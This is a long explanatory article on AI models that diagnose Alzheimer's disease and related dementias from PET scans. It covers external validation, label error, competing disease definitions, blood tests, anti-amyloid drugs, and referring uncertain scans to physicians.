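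Kim and colleagues trained a network to predict from an FDG PET scan whether the same person's amyloid PET scan would be positive. Its AUC was 0.81 on data from the training sources and 0.80 at another hospital, in Seoul. The network transferred well, but its AUC stayed near 0.8 even though it was trained for exactly this question, probably because sugar uptake gives limited information about amyloid. A network trained on doctors' diagnoses should therefore not be expected to score 0.96 against biomarker labels. About 0.8 is a fairer comparison for the biomarker group in Buenos Aires, although the patients in the two studies differed.

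The labels for the 594 patients probably had the opposite effect, because they depended partly on the same FDG scan that the network had to classify. Someone with amyloid but normal sugar uptake, who would have been hard to classify, fitted neither definition. This may be why the network did better in this group than in the other, even though both groups came from the same institute and scanner.

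The choice of participants and scans also inflated the ADNI score of 0.96. Massaroli and colleagues left out people with MCI unless they had previously been cognitively normal or later developed Alzheimer's disease. For those who developed it, they used the latest scan at which the person had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. These choices removed many borderline cases. When they trained the network to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, MCI and normal cognition, with per-image scaling, its ADNI score was 0.83, while its scores in Buenos Aires hardly changed (0.71 and 0.81). Three-way and two-way scores are not directly comparable, but much of the apparent drop between ADNI and Buenos Aires may be due to an unusually easy ADNI test.

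The fall from 0.96 to 0.73 therefore combines the effects of population, scanner and labels, and does not show that the network works less well on Latin Americans as such. To test that, researchers would have to diagnose the Buenos Aires patients by ADNI's rules and scan them under ADNI's protocol. A hospital considering the model has less need to separate the causes, since all of them would affect its patients.

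### How rarely researchers test this

In *Comparative Diagnostic Accuracy of AI-Assisted Fluorine-18 Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies of programs that detect Alzheimer's disease from FDG PET, MRI or both. Thirty-three used ADNI data, and only five included external validation. Even five is an overcount, because one of them, an MRI study, took its training and test scans from different phases of ADNI.

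In studies of moderate or high quality, deep learning on FDG PET had a pooled AUC of 0.97 for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, which is much easier than the task a memory clinic faces. Wang and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the FDG PET literature as a whole, meaning that studies with good results were more likely to be published. They acknowledge that they may have overestimated accuracy further by preferring each study's best results.

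Only three of the FDG PET results came from external validation, too few to calculate a pooled AUC. Sensitivity was 87 percent and specificity 95 percent in these three, close to the 90 and 93 percent from internal tests. This is evidence against a general collapse in accuracy, but two of the three results came from scans at the same hospital in Seoul.

One of these was a study by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), *Multi-slice representational learning of convolutional neural network for Alzheimer's disease classification*. Their network, trained on ADNI, was 91 percent accurate on other ADNI scans and 86 percent accurate on 151 scans from Seoul. They report that the difference was not significant, but with so few scans the result is compatible with anything from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 11. Two other networks they tested lost 8 and 9 points. The Seoul groups may also have been easier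 to separate because the healthy participants were almost eight years younger on average than the patients, and ageing lowers sugar uptake. The two ADNI groups were about the same age.

The problem extends beyond PET. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* (2026) cites a review in which 16 percent of 44 deep-learning studies of Alzheimer's disease reported external validation. In one comparison, accuracy fell by 28 points once the researchers validated the model properly. Huang and colleagues found that most studies addressing the problem look only at scanners and imaging protocols. Some look at other sites, but few examine whether a model works across ages and ethnic groups or still works years later.

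### Diseases that are not on the list

A network can answer only with the diagnoses its developers gave it. Most classification networks end with a step called softmax, which turns a raw score for each diagnosis into a probability:

probability of a diagnosis = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the diagnoses

The probabilities always add up to 100 percent and depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a network gives a scan raw scores of 5 for Alzheimer's disease, 3 for dementia with Lewy bodies, and 2 each for MCI and healthy. The probability of Alzheimer's disease is 81 percent. If the scan matched none of the four well and the scores were −3, −5, −6 and −6, the probability would still be 81 percent. A doctor who saw only the probabilities could not tell whether the scan matched Alzheimer's disease well or just less poorly than the other three.

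Etminani and colleagues tested their network on scans from eight patients with frontotemporal dementia, which was not one of the four categories it could assign. It classified five as having Alzheimer's disease and three as healthy.

Eight patients are too few to show which of these errors is more common, but every answer was bound to be wrong. The researchers thought the five patients classified as having Alzheimer's disease had probably lost activity in the parietal lobes, as Alzheimer's patients do, and they regarded the results as consistent with the patterns the network had learned. That is a reasonable explanation, but those five patients could still have gone on to further tests or treatment for the wrong disease, and the other three could have been told that their scans were normal.

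Physicians also mistake frontotemporal dementia for healthy ageing, as they often did in the Lille comparison. But a physician in a clinic can report that a scan is abnormal and fits no common pattern, or name a disease that no one had suggested.

Alzheimer's disease accounts for 60 to 70 percent of dementia cases worldwide, according to Huang and colleagues. A network that can choose only between Alzheimer's disease, MCI and "healthy" has no correct answer for most of the other cases.

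Developers can add to the list of diagnoses a model chooses from. *Deep learning for FDG-PET classification in patients with Alzheimer's disease* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) covers Alzheimer's disease, dementia with Lewy bodies and the combination of the two, which a list of mutually exclusive diagnoses leaves out. But there may never be enough scans of rare diseases for training, and an "other" category is only as broad as the examples in it. Software can also try to flag scans unlike those in the training data. Such software might have been able to use the internal features of Etminani and colleagues' network, which placed all eight frontotemporal scans close together, although the network's output did not indicate that they were unusual.

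### Why amyloid models have transferred better

Fan, Ponisio and colleagues (2024), in *AmyloidPETNet*, trained a network to classify amyloid PET scans as positive or negative, using 1,538 ADNI scans with a single tracer, florbetapir. Its AUC was 0.97 on other ADNI scans with that tracer, 0.95 on scans from a separate research collection and 0.98 on scans from the A4 prevention trial. On scans with other tracers, the AUC was at least 0.97. *Deep Learning-Driven Estimation of Centiloid Scales from Amyloid PET Images* describes another network that worked across tracers. It was trained to estimate the amount of amyloid from scans with one tracer, then applied to four others without retraining.

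These models probably transferred so well mainly because of how the scans were labelled. Fan and colleagues counted a scan as positive if average uptake in the cortex, divided by uptake in a reference region, was above a cutoff. Software can calculate this label from the scan in much the same way at every hospital. The network has to reproduce a measurement, whereas a network that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from FDG PET has to predict a judgement that doctors based partly on information outside the scan.

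This task also needs only two answers, since uptake is either above the cutoff or not. A patient with frontotemporal dementia and no amyloid has a correct label, "negative," even if the network never trained on that disease. The signal is also easier to see, because plaques usually affect large areas of the cortex. According to *SPECT and PET imaging of Alzheimer's disease revisited*, maps of AmyloidPETNet's attention matched the patterns in grey and white matter that amyloid should produce. Human readers find the task fairly easy too. *Estimation of brain amyloid accumulation using deep learning* cites a study in which three readers agreed on 93 percent of yes-or-no readings.

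Performance was less convincing on borderline scans. Fan and colleagues found that the network agreed almost perfectly with physicians on scans from the Centiloid Project (kappa 0.93), but much less on a sample of mostly equivocal scans from the A4 trial (kappa 0.39). The physicians may have misread some of the scans on which they and the network disagreed, but a clinic could not assume that the network had read them correctly.

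The tests also left out many of the patients who are difficult to diagnose in a memory clinic. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can Deep Learning Automate Amyloid Positivity Assessment on Brain PET Imaging?* (2024) reports that most participants came from Alzheimer's research cohorts, which had largely excluded people with vascular disease or a second degenerative disease. Even a correct positive result shows only that amyloid is present, which is not enough for a diagnosis.

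### Local testing and monitoring for drift

Before using a model, a hospital can test it on scans from its own past patients. The test should use consecutive patients, the software version the hospital intends to install and the threshold it intends to apply. The hospital should check calibration as well as sensitivity and specificity, and examine results separately for each scanner and for groups such as younger patients. The test must include people with other dementias to show how the model handles diseases it was not trained on.

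The main obstacle to testing a model at a hospital is finding enough patients. If the true sensitivity is about 85 percent, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 50 patients with the disease, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 200. To test predictions about MCI, the hospital also needs patients whose outcomes it already knows, so their scans will be several years old. If the hospital has replaced its scanner since then, the test will measure the model's performance on images from the old scanner.

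Phantom scans can partly fill this gap. The hospital scans the same artificial brain on both machines, compares resolution and noise, and adjusts the reconstruction or smoothing until the images are similar. *Data-Driven Image-Based Protocol for Brain PET Image Harmonization* describes this as the usual approach in multi-centre studies. This approach cannot show whether the model's diagnoses are correct.

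If the model performs poorly, its developer may be able to adapt it with local scans. Huang and colleagues note that some methods need no diagnoses for these scans, because they only align the new images with the old ones. Others need a limited number of labelled cases. The hospital then has to test the adapted model on patients whose scans weren't used to adapt it, or it will overestimate the improvement.

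A model that passes testing can still get worse later, a problem known as drift. Zahran and colleagues recommend watching for it after changes to scanners or protocols. Drift can also occur if referring doctors start sending different patients or the criteria for diagnosis change.

The quickest warning sign is a change in the share of scans that the model calls positive. If a model normally calls 20 percent positive and a department performs 100 scans a month, the monthly number of positives would usually vary by chance between 12 and 28. If the share rose to 33 percent, as it did when the 2018 network moved from ADNI to the UCSF hospital, the number would probably be outside that range within a month. A department with 20 scans a month would see about seven positives instead of four, which could easily be chance, so it might need several months to notice the change.

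More positive readings than usual could mean that the new scanner has shifted the scores or that the clinic is seeing sicker patients. To find the cause, staff can repeat the phantom scan, compare the brightness and noise of recent images with older ones, and ask a physician to read a sample without seeing the model's answers. They can also rerun a fixed set of old scans after each software update. Because the scans are the same, any change in the answers comes from the software.

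A stable number of positive scans can also be misleading, because a model that misses more cases may also raise enough false alarms to keep the number unchanged. The only way to detect this is to record every score at the time of the scan and compare it with the patient's diagnosis years later.

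## What an Alzheimer's diagnosis rests on besides the scan

A hospital can check a model against its patients' later diagnoses only if those diagnoses are right. Doctors make a fair number of mistakes when diagnosing Alzheimer's disease in living patients, and experts disagree about what the disease is. Both problems affect published sensitivity and specificity figures. They also affect the patient, because a good diagnosis draws on a lot of information that no PET scan contains.

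### What counts as the correct answer

Most studies of these models use the diagnosis doctors reached by the end of follow-up. This standard takes account of how the patient fared, but the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease overlap with those of other dementias. Some studies instead use biomarkers, which are measurable signs of amyloid or tau in a PET scan, spinal fluid or blood. A biomarker can show that the proteins are present but not that they cause the symptoms. Autopsy is the most thorough check because a pathologist can look for every disease in the brain, but few patients have one, and it usually comes years after the scan.

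Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases*, compared doctors' diagnoses with autopsy findings for 455 people from a Munich brain bank, all of whom had a neurodegenerative disease. Doctors had recognised Alzheimer's disease in 77 percent of the 132 people who mainly had it. Of the 136 people they had diagnosed with it, a quarter mainly had something else, most often Lewy body disease. If a patient had received several diagnoses over the years, the researchers counted the correct one, which favoured the doctors. But the study included no autopsies after 2017, and few patients had biomarker tests before then, so doctors today may do better.

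Doctors miss Alzheimer's disease most often at the early stage, when detection is supposed to help. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* (Wei, Masurkar and Razavian, 2023) used records from American Alzheimer's centres to compare diagnoses at each stage with later autopsies. The percentages below, calculated here from the paper's counts, show how well doctors recognised Alzheimer's pathology, whether or not the person also had Lewy bodies.

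| Stage at diagnosis | People with the pathology whom doctors diagnosed | People without it whom doctors cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Very mild impairment | 516 of 850 (61%) | 283 of 412 (69%) |
| Mild dementia | 929 of 1,050 (88%) | 188 of 318 (59%) |
| Moderate dementia | 612 of 671 (91%) | 103 of 160 (64%) |
| Severe dementia | 420 of 478 (88%) | 89 of 131 (68%) |

Some of the apparent misses in the first row may not have been mistakes. On average, more than six years passed between that visit and the autopsy, and the pathology could have developed further in the meantime. Diagnoses were least accurate for Black participants at every stage except the first, though only 58 of the 1,920 participants were Black.

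Even an autopsy does not always show what caused a person's symptoms. *Ante-mortem cognitive trajectories associated with Aβ and tau biomarker profiles* reports that 150 of 402 people with both amyloid and tau pathology at autopsy were cognitively normal at their last visit. Amyloid and tau may therefore not be the cause of a person's memory problems, especially if the brain also shows strokes or Lewy bodies.

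### How wrong labels distort the scores

A reader whose interpretations always agreed with the autopsy would score 86 percent for accuracy if researchers compared those readings with the doctors' diagnoses of the 455 people in Munich. The reader would seem to miss 34 of 136 Alzheimer's cases and to raise 30 false alarms. A program that reproduced the doctors' diagnoses exactly would score 100 percent, although it would be wrong about one person in seven.

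Wrong labels can also hide a difference between two readers. If a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, then

measured difference in accuracy = true difference × (1 − 2e)

With 14 percent of the labels wrong, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to about 7.

Doctors, however, make systematic mistakes. They often diagnose Lewy body disease as Alzheimer's disease, and a network trained on their diagnoses can learn to do the same. If similar doctors label the test cases, the network is scored as correct when it repeats their mistakes, and a physician who correctly recognises Lewy body disease is scored as wrong. Label error can therefore make the model falsely appear better than physicians, as well as hide a real advantage. Without autopsies, nobody can tell how much this contributed to the models' leads in published comparisons.

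The Ljubljana comparison was also open to a distortion called incorporation bias, because the doctors who made the final diagnoses knew the scan readings. Suppose a reader is right about 80 percent of patients. If doctors adopt the reading as their diagnosis for a quarter of the patients and diagnose the rest correctly on their own, the reader's measured accuracy will be 85 percent. In the 2018 study, the 40 hospital patients had their scans as part of their care, so their doctors had probably seen the original reports. This would have raised the measured accuracy of any reader who agreed with those reports. It may have helped the study's physicians more than the network, but the published results are not enough to work out by how much.

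For patients with MCI, the label also depends on how long researchers follow them. If 12 percent of the patients still free of dementia develop Alzheimer's dementia each year, 23 out of 100 will have it after two years and 47 after five. A model that identified exactly those 47 at the start would have a perfect score at five years. At two years, its specificity would be only 69 percent, because 24 of the 47 would not yet have dementia and would count as false positives.

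Many studies follow some patients for much longer than others, so some of their "stable" patients have had little time to decline. Longer follow-up reduces this problem, but it also allows more time for a stroke or another disease to contribute to a dementia that no one could have predicted from the scan. Researchers can limit both problems by fixing the follow-up period in advance and reporting separately on patients who left before it ended.

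### Two definitions of Alzheimer's disease

In 2024, two groups of experts published conflicting definitions of Alzheimer's disease. *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), written for an Alzheimer's Association workgroup, defines the disease by its biology. One abnormal result on an accurate test for amyloid, or for certain forms of tau that change early, is enough for a diagnosis, with or without symptoms. Amyloid PET qualifies, as do some spinal fluid and blood tests. Jack and colleagues want any such test to be at least 90 percent accurate in the patients it is meant for.

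In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, written for the International Working Group, Dubois, Villain and colleagues (2024) also require symptoms for a diagnosis. They consider most cognitively normal people with amyloid to be only at risk. The exceptions are people who are almost certain to develop symptoms, such as carriers of certain rare mutations, whom they describe as having presymptomatic Alzheimer's disease.

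| Person | Alzheimer's Association | International Working Group |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition, amyloid on PET | Alzheimer's disease | At risk |
| Normal cognition, amyloid and widespread tau on PET | Alzheimer's disease | Presymptomatic Alzheimer's disease |
| MCI with typical memory problems, amyloid on PET | Alzheimer's disease | Alzheimer's disease |
| MCI with a typical FDG PET pattern, no test for amyloid or tau | Not established | Not established |

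The last row matters most for FDG PET models. Jack and colleagues classify FDG PET as a non-specific marker because nerve cells also fail in other brain diseases. However well a network reads an FDG scan, the result can suggest Alzheimer's disease but not establish it under either definition.

The two groups mainly disagree about people without symptoms. Sperling (2026), in *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms*, defends the biological definition by comparing Alzheimer's to cancer, diabetes and heart disease, which doctors diagnose before patients feel ill. Treatment may also work best before many nerve cells have been damaged. Sperling finds it inconsistent to require symptoms in most people but accept "presymptomatic disease" in carriers of a mutation.

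Dubois and colleagues treat those carriers differently because almost all of them develop dementia, while most people with amyloid do not. They cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with amyloid has a 21.9 percent lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, only 1.7 times that of a man without amyloid. In research cohorts, 17 percent of cognitively normal people with amyloid alone progressed to MCI over six years. Dubois and colleagues also worry that a purely biological definition could lead regulators to approve drugs that clear amyloid without helping patients. High doses of one antibody, gantenerumab, cleared about as much amyloid as an approved drug but had no clinical benefit.

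According to Sperling, more than half of people without symptoms who have high levels of both amyloid and tau progress to MCI or dementia within five years. Patient Care Online's *Plasma p-Tau217 Estimates Long-Term Cognitive Impairment Risk in Asymptomatic Adults* (2026) describes a pooled analysis of nearly 2,700 people without symptoms who had a blood test for p-tau217, a form of tau. Those with more than twice the average level had an estimated 38 percent risk of cognitive impairment within five years and 78 percent within ten.

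For an individual, an estimate of this kind is more informative than either "disease" or "at risk." If a clinic has to use a label, the International Working Group's fits most people with amyloid better, because many would take a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease to mean that dementia is coming. The biological definition is more useful in prevention research, where researchers can use it to identify whom to enrol. The two groups differ less in practice than in their definitions. Both advise against routinely testing people without symptoms outside research, and *Should all MCI with Alzheimer's biological diagnosis receive anti-amyloid therapy?* notes that both count MCI with positive biomarkers as symptomatic Alzheimer's disease.

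A claim that a model detects "early Alzheimer's" is therefore incomplete without a definition of the disease. About a third of the ADNI participants with normal cognition had amyloid in the data that Kim and colleagues used. A program that detected amyloid perfectly and called it Alzheimer's disease would make no errors among participants with normal cognition under the Alzheimer's Association's definition, but it could raise false alarms for that third under the International Working Group's. The early cases in the 2018 study fit neither definition exactly, because they were people whom doctors later diagnosed clinically.

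### A patient with a positive reading

A hypothetical 72-year-old retired bookkeeper has been forgetting appointments for about a year. A network has assigned her FDG PET scan an 80 percent probability of Alzheimer's disease. The neurologist she sees next has to work out whether the network is right, whether anything else is affecting her memory, and what she wants to do.

The neurologist talks to her and, with her permission, to her daughter, because people with memory problems may not notice all of them. If she still pays her bills and manages her medicines, she has MCI and not dementia. The neurologist asks how the trouble began, because Alzheimer's disease usually begins with gradual forgetting of recent events, while a sudden start suggests a stroke. The neurologist also asks about changes in behaviour and about signs of dementia with Lewy bodies, which include hallucinations, alertness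 that comes and goes, and acting out dreams.

A physical examination may reveal slow movement or stiffness, which at this stage are more typical of Lewy body disease than of Alzheimer's. Memory and thinking tests show which of the patient's abilities have declined compared with people of the same age and education. A low score could also reflect poor hearing, anxiety or an unfamiliar language, which the neurologist can notice during the test.

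Some medicines and several treatable conditions can cause memory problems or make them worse. The conditions include depression, sleep apnoea, heavy drinking, an underactive thyroid and vitamin B12 deficiency. Suppose the bookkeeper takes oxybutynin for an overactive bladder. The drug blocks acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that the brain needs for memory, so switching to another drug might help her even if she also has Alzheimer's disease. After a positive scan, it is easy to skip checking for these other causes, because the scan already seems to explain the symptoms.

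An MRI scan can show strokes, a tumour, bleeding beneath the skull or a build-up of fluid, some of which surgeons can treat. It can also show tiny old bleeds in the brain, which may cause no symptoms but make some Alzheimer's drugs more dangerous.

Even a correct diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease may be incomplete. In the study by Wei and colleagues, doctors diagnosed 621 people at the earliest stage with Alzheimer's disease and no Lewy body disease. At autopsy, 200 of them had both, and another 123 did not have significant Alzheimer's pathology. *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia* reports on 1,020 people who had Lewy bodies in the outer layer of the brain. Doctors had recognised Lewy body disease in 419 and diagnosed 483 with Alzheimer's disease alone. Missing Lewy body disease matters for treatment because people who have it can react severely to some antipsychotic drugs.

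The figures come from specialist centres, so even an expert may miss a second disease. But unlike a network that has to choose one diagnosis from a list, the neurologist can at least record two diagnoses, or arrange another examination in six months if the bookkeeper starts to hallucinate.

### What a blood test adds

The neurologist can now check for amyloid with a blood test before ordering another scan. The FDA has cleared four blood tests for this purpose (Park, 2026, *Who Should Get a Blood Test for Alzheimer's Disease?*), two of them in August 2026. One of those two, PrecivityAD2, is for adults aged 40 or over with symptoms (Alzheimer's Association, 2026, *Statement on FDA Clearance of PrecivityAD2 Blood Test for Alzheimer's Diagnosis*). The other, Elecsys pTau217, measures a single protein and is also for use in primary care. The Alzheimer's Association notes in its *Statement on FDA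 Clearance of Elecsys pTau217 Blood Test for Alzheimer's Diagnosis* (2026) that no single test can diagnose the disease on its own. Its workgroup's criteria do allow a diagnosis from one abnormal biomarker, but a biomarker cannot show whether the disease is causing a particular patient's symptoms.

The first test cleared, Lumipulse, measures the ratio of p-tau217 to a form of amyloid in the blood. In its decision summary, the FDA treats a ratio of 0.00738 or higher as positive and recommends considering further tests for anyone with a ratio from 0.00371 to 0.00737. A positive result means amyloid is likely present in the brain but does not establish a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The test is not intended for screening or for use on its own.

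These cutoffs have not worked equally well in every setting. *Accuracy of FDA-Cleared Alzheimer's Blood Test Evaluated in a Real-World Cohort* (Practical Neurology, 2025) describes a study of two groups of people with cognitive impairment. In a research cohort of 101, the test had a sensitivity of 99 percent and a specificity of 85 percent. Among 252 patients at a specialist clinic, its sensitivity was 100 percent but specificity was only 23 percent.

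The published rates imply that about 70 percent of each group had amyloid, so a difference in prevalence cannot explain the gap. At the clinic, a positive result raised the probability of amyloid only from about 70 to 75 percent. The test could still separate the patients well, because when the researchers used their own laboratory's cutoffs, specificity at the clinic rose to 79 percent and sensitivity stayed at 100 percent. *FDA-Cleared Alzheimer's Disease Blood Test Has Many False-Positive Results* (2026), an article in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, reports that the researchers suspected the chemical reagents. A blood test, like a network, can rank patients well and still have the wrong threshold for a particular hospital.

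Suppose that before the blood test, the bookkeeper has a 50 percent chance of having amyloid. If the laboratory used the p-tau217 threshold that worked best at that clinic (98 percent sensitivity and 84 percent specificity), a positive result would raise the probability to 86 percent. With the FDA-cleared cutoffs for the ratio, a positive result would raise it to 56 percent. A negative result at the p-tau217 threshold would lower the probability to about 2 percent, and the neurologist would have to look for another cause, whatever probability the network had given the scan.

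Her medical history also affects how much weight the result deserves. Kidney disease can alter p-tau217 levels, and a past head injury can make the test less reliable. HMP Global Learning Network describes a study of 272 older American veterans in which the Lumipulse ratio was less accurate in those with a past traumatic brain injury, mostly because it missed more people with amyloid.

If the blood result is unclear, the neurologist can order amyloid PET or test the spinal fluid. Amyloid PET was once hard to obtain in the United States because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid for only one scan per person and only within a clinical study. Medicare dropped this national restriction in October 2023 and left coverage decisions to its regional contractors. In 2025 the FDA broadened the labels of the amyloid tracers to include choosing patients for drugs that remove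 amyloid.

### Before lecanemab or donanemab

Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain. Their American labels cover people with MCI or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, and doctors must confirm that a patient has amyloid before starting treatment. A positive FDG reading does not meet this requirement, whether it comes from a physician or a network.

The main evidence comes from two trials, each of which had more than 1,700 participants and lasted about 18 months. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) reports the lecanemab results, and *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (Sims et al., 2023) reports the donanemab results.

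| | Lecanemab | Placebo | Donanemab | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worsening on an 18-point dementia scale | 1.21 | 1.66 | 1.72 | 2.42 |
| Brain swelling on MRI | 12.6% | 1.7% | 24.0% | 2.1% |
| Bleeding in or around the brain on MRI | 17.3% | 9.0% | 31.4% | 13.6% |

Both drugs slowed the decline by less than a point on average, and neither stopped it. The two trials enrolled somewhat different patients, so the table does not show which drug is better or safer. Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but about 3 percent of people taking lecanemab and 6 percent of those taking donanemab had symptoms from it, such as headache or confusion. Investigators linked three deaths in the donanemab group to the treatment.

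The risk of swelling varies greatly between patients. In the lecanemab trial, swelling occurred in about 5 percent of people without the gene variant APOE ε4, 11 percent of those with one copy and 33 percent of those with two. A more gradual dosing schedule for donanemab, which the FDA added to the drug's label in 2025, reduced the share of patients with swelling at 24 weeks from 24 to 14 percent.

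Before prescribing either drug, the neurologist would look for old bleeds on the bookkeeper's MRI, ask whether she takes blood thinners and offer a test for APOE ε4. The bookkeeper would also need repeated MRI scans during treatment. If she had no amyloid, the drug could not help her. In the 2018 hospital test, nearly half of the network's positive readings were false alarms, so a positive reading is a good reason to test for amyloid but not to start treatment.

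### The harm of a wrong or unwanted label

A diagnosis can do harm even if no treatment follows. Worst Pills, Best Pills lists anxiety and discrimination by health insurers, long-term care insurers and retirement communities among the possible effects of a false positive. Dubois and colleagues are particularly concerned about people whose mild forgetfulness comes from poor attention or normal ageing. Such a person may have amyloid that will never cause symptoms, so even an accurate test result can lead to a misleading diagnosis.

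Many people can learn their amyloid status without lasting distress. Dubois and colleagues cite many studies on the safety of telling cognitively normal people their status, and stress that how doctors explain the result matters a great deal. People who volunteer for such research have usually chosen to find out, and researchers prepare them for the result. Someone who unexpectedly finds "Alzheimer's disease, 80 percent" in an online medical record has had no such preparation.

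Before ordering a biomarker test, the neurologist should therefore ask the bookkeeper what she wants to know. She may want an answer because she hopes to take one of the drugs. If she would refuse them or cannot take them safely, she may prefer to treat the treatable causes and see how her memory changes. Her choice can also affect her children, because they can learn something about their own risk from an APOE result.

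A hospital could easily run an Alzheimer's model on every FDG brain scan, including those done for epilepsy or a tumour. It would then have Alzheimer's probabilities for people who had never asked about their memory. Because the disease is much less common in this group than among memory clinic patients, a larger share of the positive readings would be wrong.

### Could a program weigh all this?

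So far, the neurologist has had information that the network lacked, but developers can remove much of that difference by also giving a program the history, the MRI scan and the test results. It is also hard to argue that only a clinician can combine this evidence properly. Autopsies showed that, at the earliest stage, doctors at specialist centres missed 39 percent of the people with Alzheimer's pathology and diagnosed the disease in 31 percent of those without it.

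*AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that combines whatever data are available for a patient, including medical and family history, medications, cognitive tests and MRI. It estimates the probability of each of ten causes of dementia, so it can flag more than one in the same person. The researchers trained and tested it on data from 51,269 people in nine datasets. Its average AUC was 0.96 for distinguishing the causes and 0.78 for people with two of them. In 100 cases, combining its estimates with neurologists' assessments gave an AUC about 26 percent higher than that of the neurologists alone.

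A program may also be able to collect the history. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues had actors playing patients consult a language model or a primary care doctor by text chat. Specialists rated the model higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. The cases covered many areas of medicine, and neither the model nor the doctors could examine the patients.

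These results seriously challenge the claim that diagnosis needs a clinician's judgement at every step. The main weakness of the dementia evidence is again the reference standard. Xue and colleagues trained their program largely on doctors' diagnoses, many of them from the same national database in which Wei and colleagues found so many errors. The doctors had also based those diagnoses on much of the information that the program received, such as the cognitive tests. An AUC of 0.96 therefore shows mainly that the program can reproduce specialists' conclusions. But its estimates also tended to agree with biomarkers and with autopsies of some participants, which is evidence that it had learned something about the underlying diseases too.

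The program also depended on people to collect good data. Staff at research centres examined the participants, interviewed relatives and recorded the answers on standard forms. In an ordinary clinic, the medication list may be out of date and nobody may have asked about dreams or hallucinations. A program that can handle missing entries will still produce an estimate, but the estimate may be poor. A language model could ask the missing questions, but someone would still have to watch the bookkeeper walk, and a doctor would have to take responsibility for changing her bladder medicine.

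Even with better data, the patient would still have to decide how much risk of brain bleeding to accept for a modest slowing of decline, and whether she wants to know her amyloid status at all. A program could explain the options and ask about her preferences, possibly taking more time than a busy neurologist would. To find out whether this leaves patients better off, researchers would have to randomly assign them to a work-up with or without the program, confirm the diagnoses with biomarkers, and follow them long enough to count missed treatable causes, drug injuries and diagnoses that people wished they had never received.

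## Referring uncertain scans to a physician

Some patients will be harder for a model to classify than others, however much information it receives. In selective classification, the model decides the clear cases and refers the rest to a physician. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea to work by Chow in 1957. Selective classification helps only if the model refers most of the scans it would get wrong. A DAT-SPECT system in Hamburg did so on scans like those it was trained on, but with a new camera it failed to refer almost half of the scans it got wrong.

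### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of scans that the model classifies without referring them to a physician. The invented model from the first section has an error rate of 17 percent when it classifies all 100 scans. When it refers the 29 scans nearest the threshold, coverage falls from 100 to 71 percent, and the error rate among the scans it still classifies falls to 11 percent (8 of 71). Referring scans from a wider band of scores would usually lower the error rate further but give the physicians more work.

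The physician also makes mistakes, so the result for patients depends on both readers:

overall error = coverage × model's error on decided scans + (1 − coverage) × physician's error on referred scans

The model would have made nine errors on the 29 referred scans. If the physician misreads six of these scans, the total falls from 17 errors to 14, but if the physician misreads nine, it stays at 17. A physician's usual accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on referred scans, because scans that are hard for the model are often hard for people too.

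### Why a network's score is a poor measure of doubt

The simplest rule, referring scans that score close to the threshold, can miss errors because deep networks tend to give scores near 0 or 1 even when they are wrong. This is partly because training keeps pushing scores towards these extremes long after the network has the right answer. For a scan labelled abnormal, the usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the score, so raising the score from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. Training does this even for scans that physicians disagreed on, because they get the same all-or-nothing labels as obvious ones.

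Kucerenko, Buddenkotte and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating label uncertainty during the training of convolutional neural networks improves performance*, found that setting aside the 5 percent of DAT-SPECT scans nearest the threshold required a band of scores from 0.036 to 0.985, on average. A scan with a score of 0.95 would therefore be among the most doubtful, although a doctor would probably read that score as near certainty.

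### The Hamburg DAT-SPECT system

Budenkotte, Apostolova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated identification of uncertain cases in deep learning-based classification*, describe a system that classifies DAT-SPECT scans as normal or as showing the reduced signal typical of neurodegeneration. It identifies uncertain cases without relying on how close a score is to the threshold. The researchers used 1,740 consecutive scans from routine care in Hamburg, 1,250 for training and 490 for testing.

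Three readers labelled the scans by eye. Each read every scan twice, with a break between sessions, and read it a third time if the first two answers differed. Each scan's label was the majority of the readers' final answers.

For each patient, software averages six slices through the striatum into a flat image. Five networks with the same design but different random starting values classify the image, and the majority result becomes the final classification.

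Two further groups of five networks determine whether the system flags the scan as uncertain. The researchers trained one group to be sensitive, so that it would miss as few reduced scans as possible. They penalised misses more heavily, showed the networks eleven reduced scans for every normal one, and counted the group's answer as "reduced" if at least two of the five networks chose it. They trained the other group the opposite way, to be specific and avoid false alarms. Both groups should give the same answer on a clearly normal or clearly reduced scan. They tend to disagree on borderline scans, and the system flags a scan when they do.

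On the 490 test scans, the main group of networks made 10 errors, an accuracy of 98.0 percent. The system flagged 21 scans (4.3 percent): 9 of the 10 misclassified scans (90 percent) and 12 of the 480 correctly classified ones (2.5 percent). It classified 99.8 percent of the 469 unflagged scans correctly. The label on the one remaining misclassified scan may have been wrong, because the researchers doubted it when they looked at the scan again. Three established methods, including the distance of the score from the threshold, caught only 40 to 80 percent of the errors when they flagged the same number of scans. The 90 percent figure is imprecise because the test had only 10 errors, and Wilson's formula gives an interval of 60 to 98 percent.

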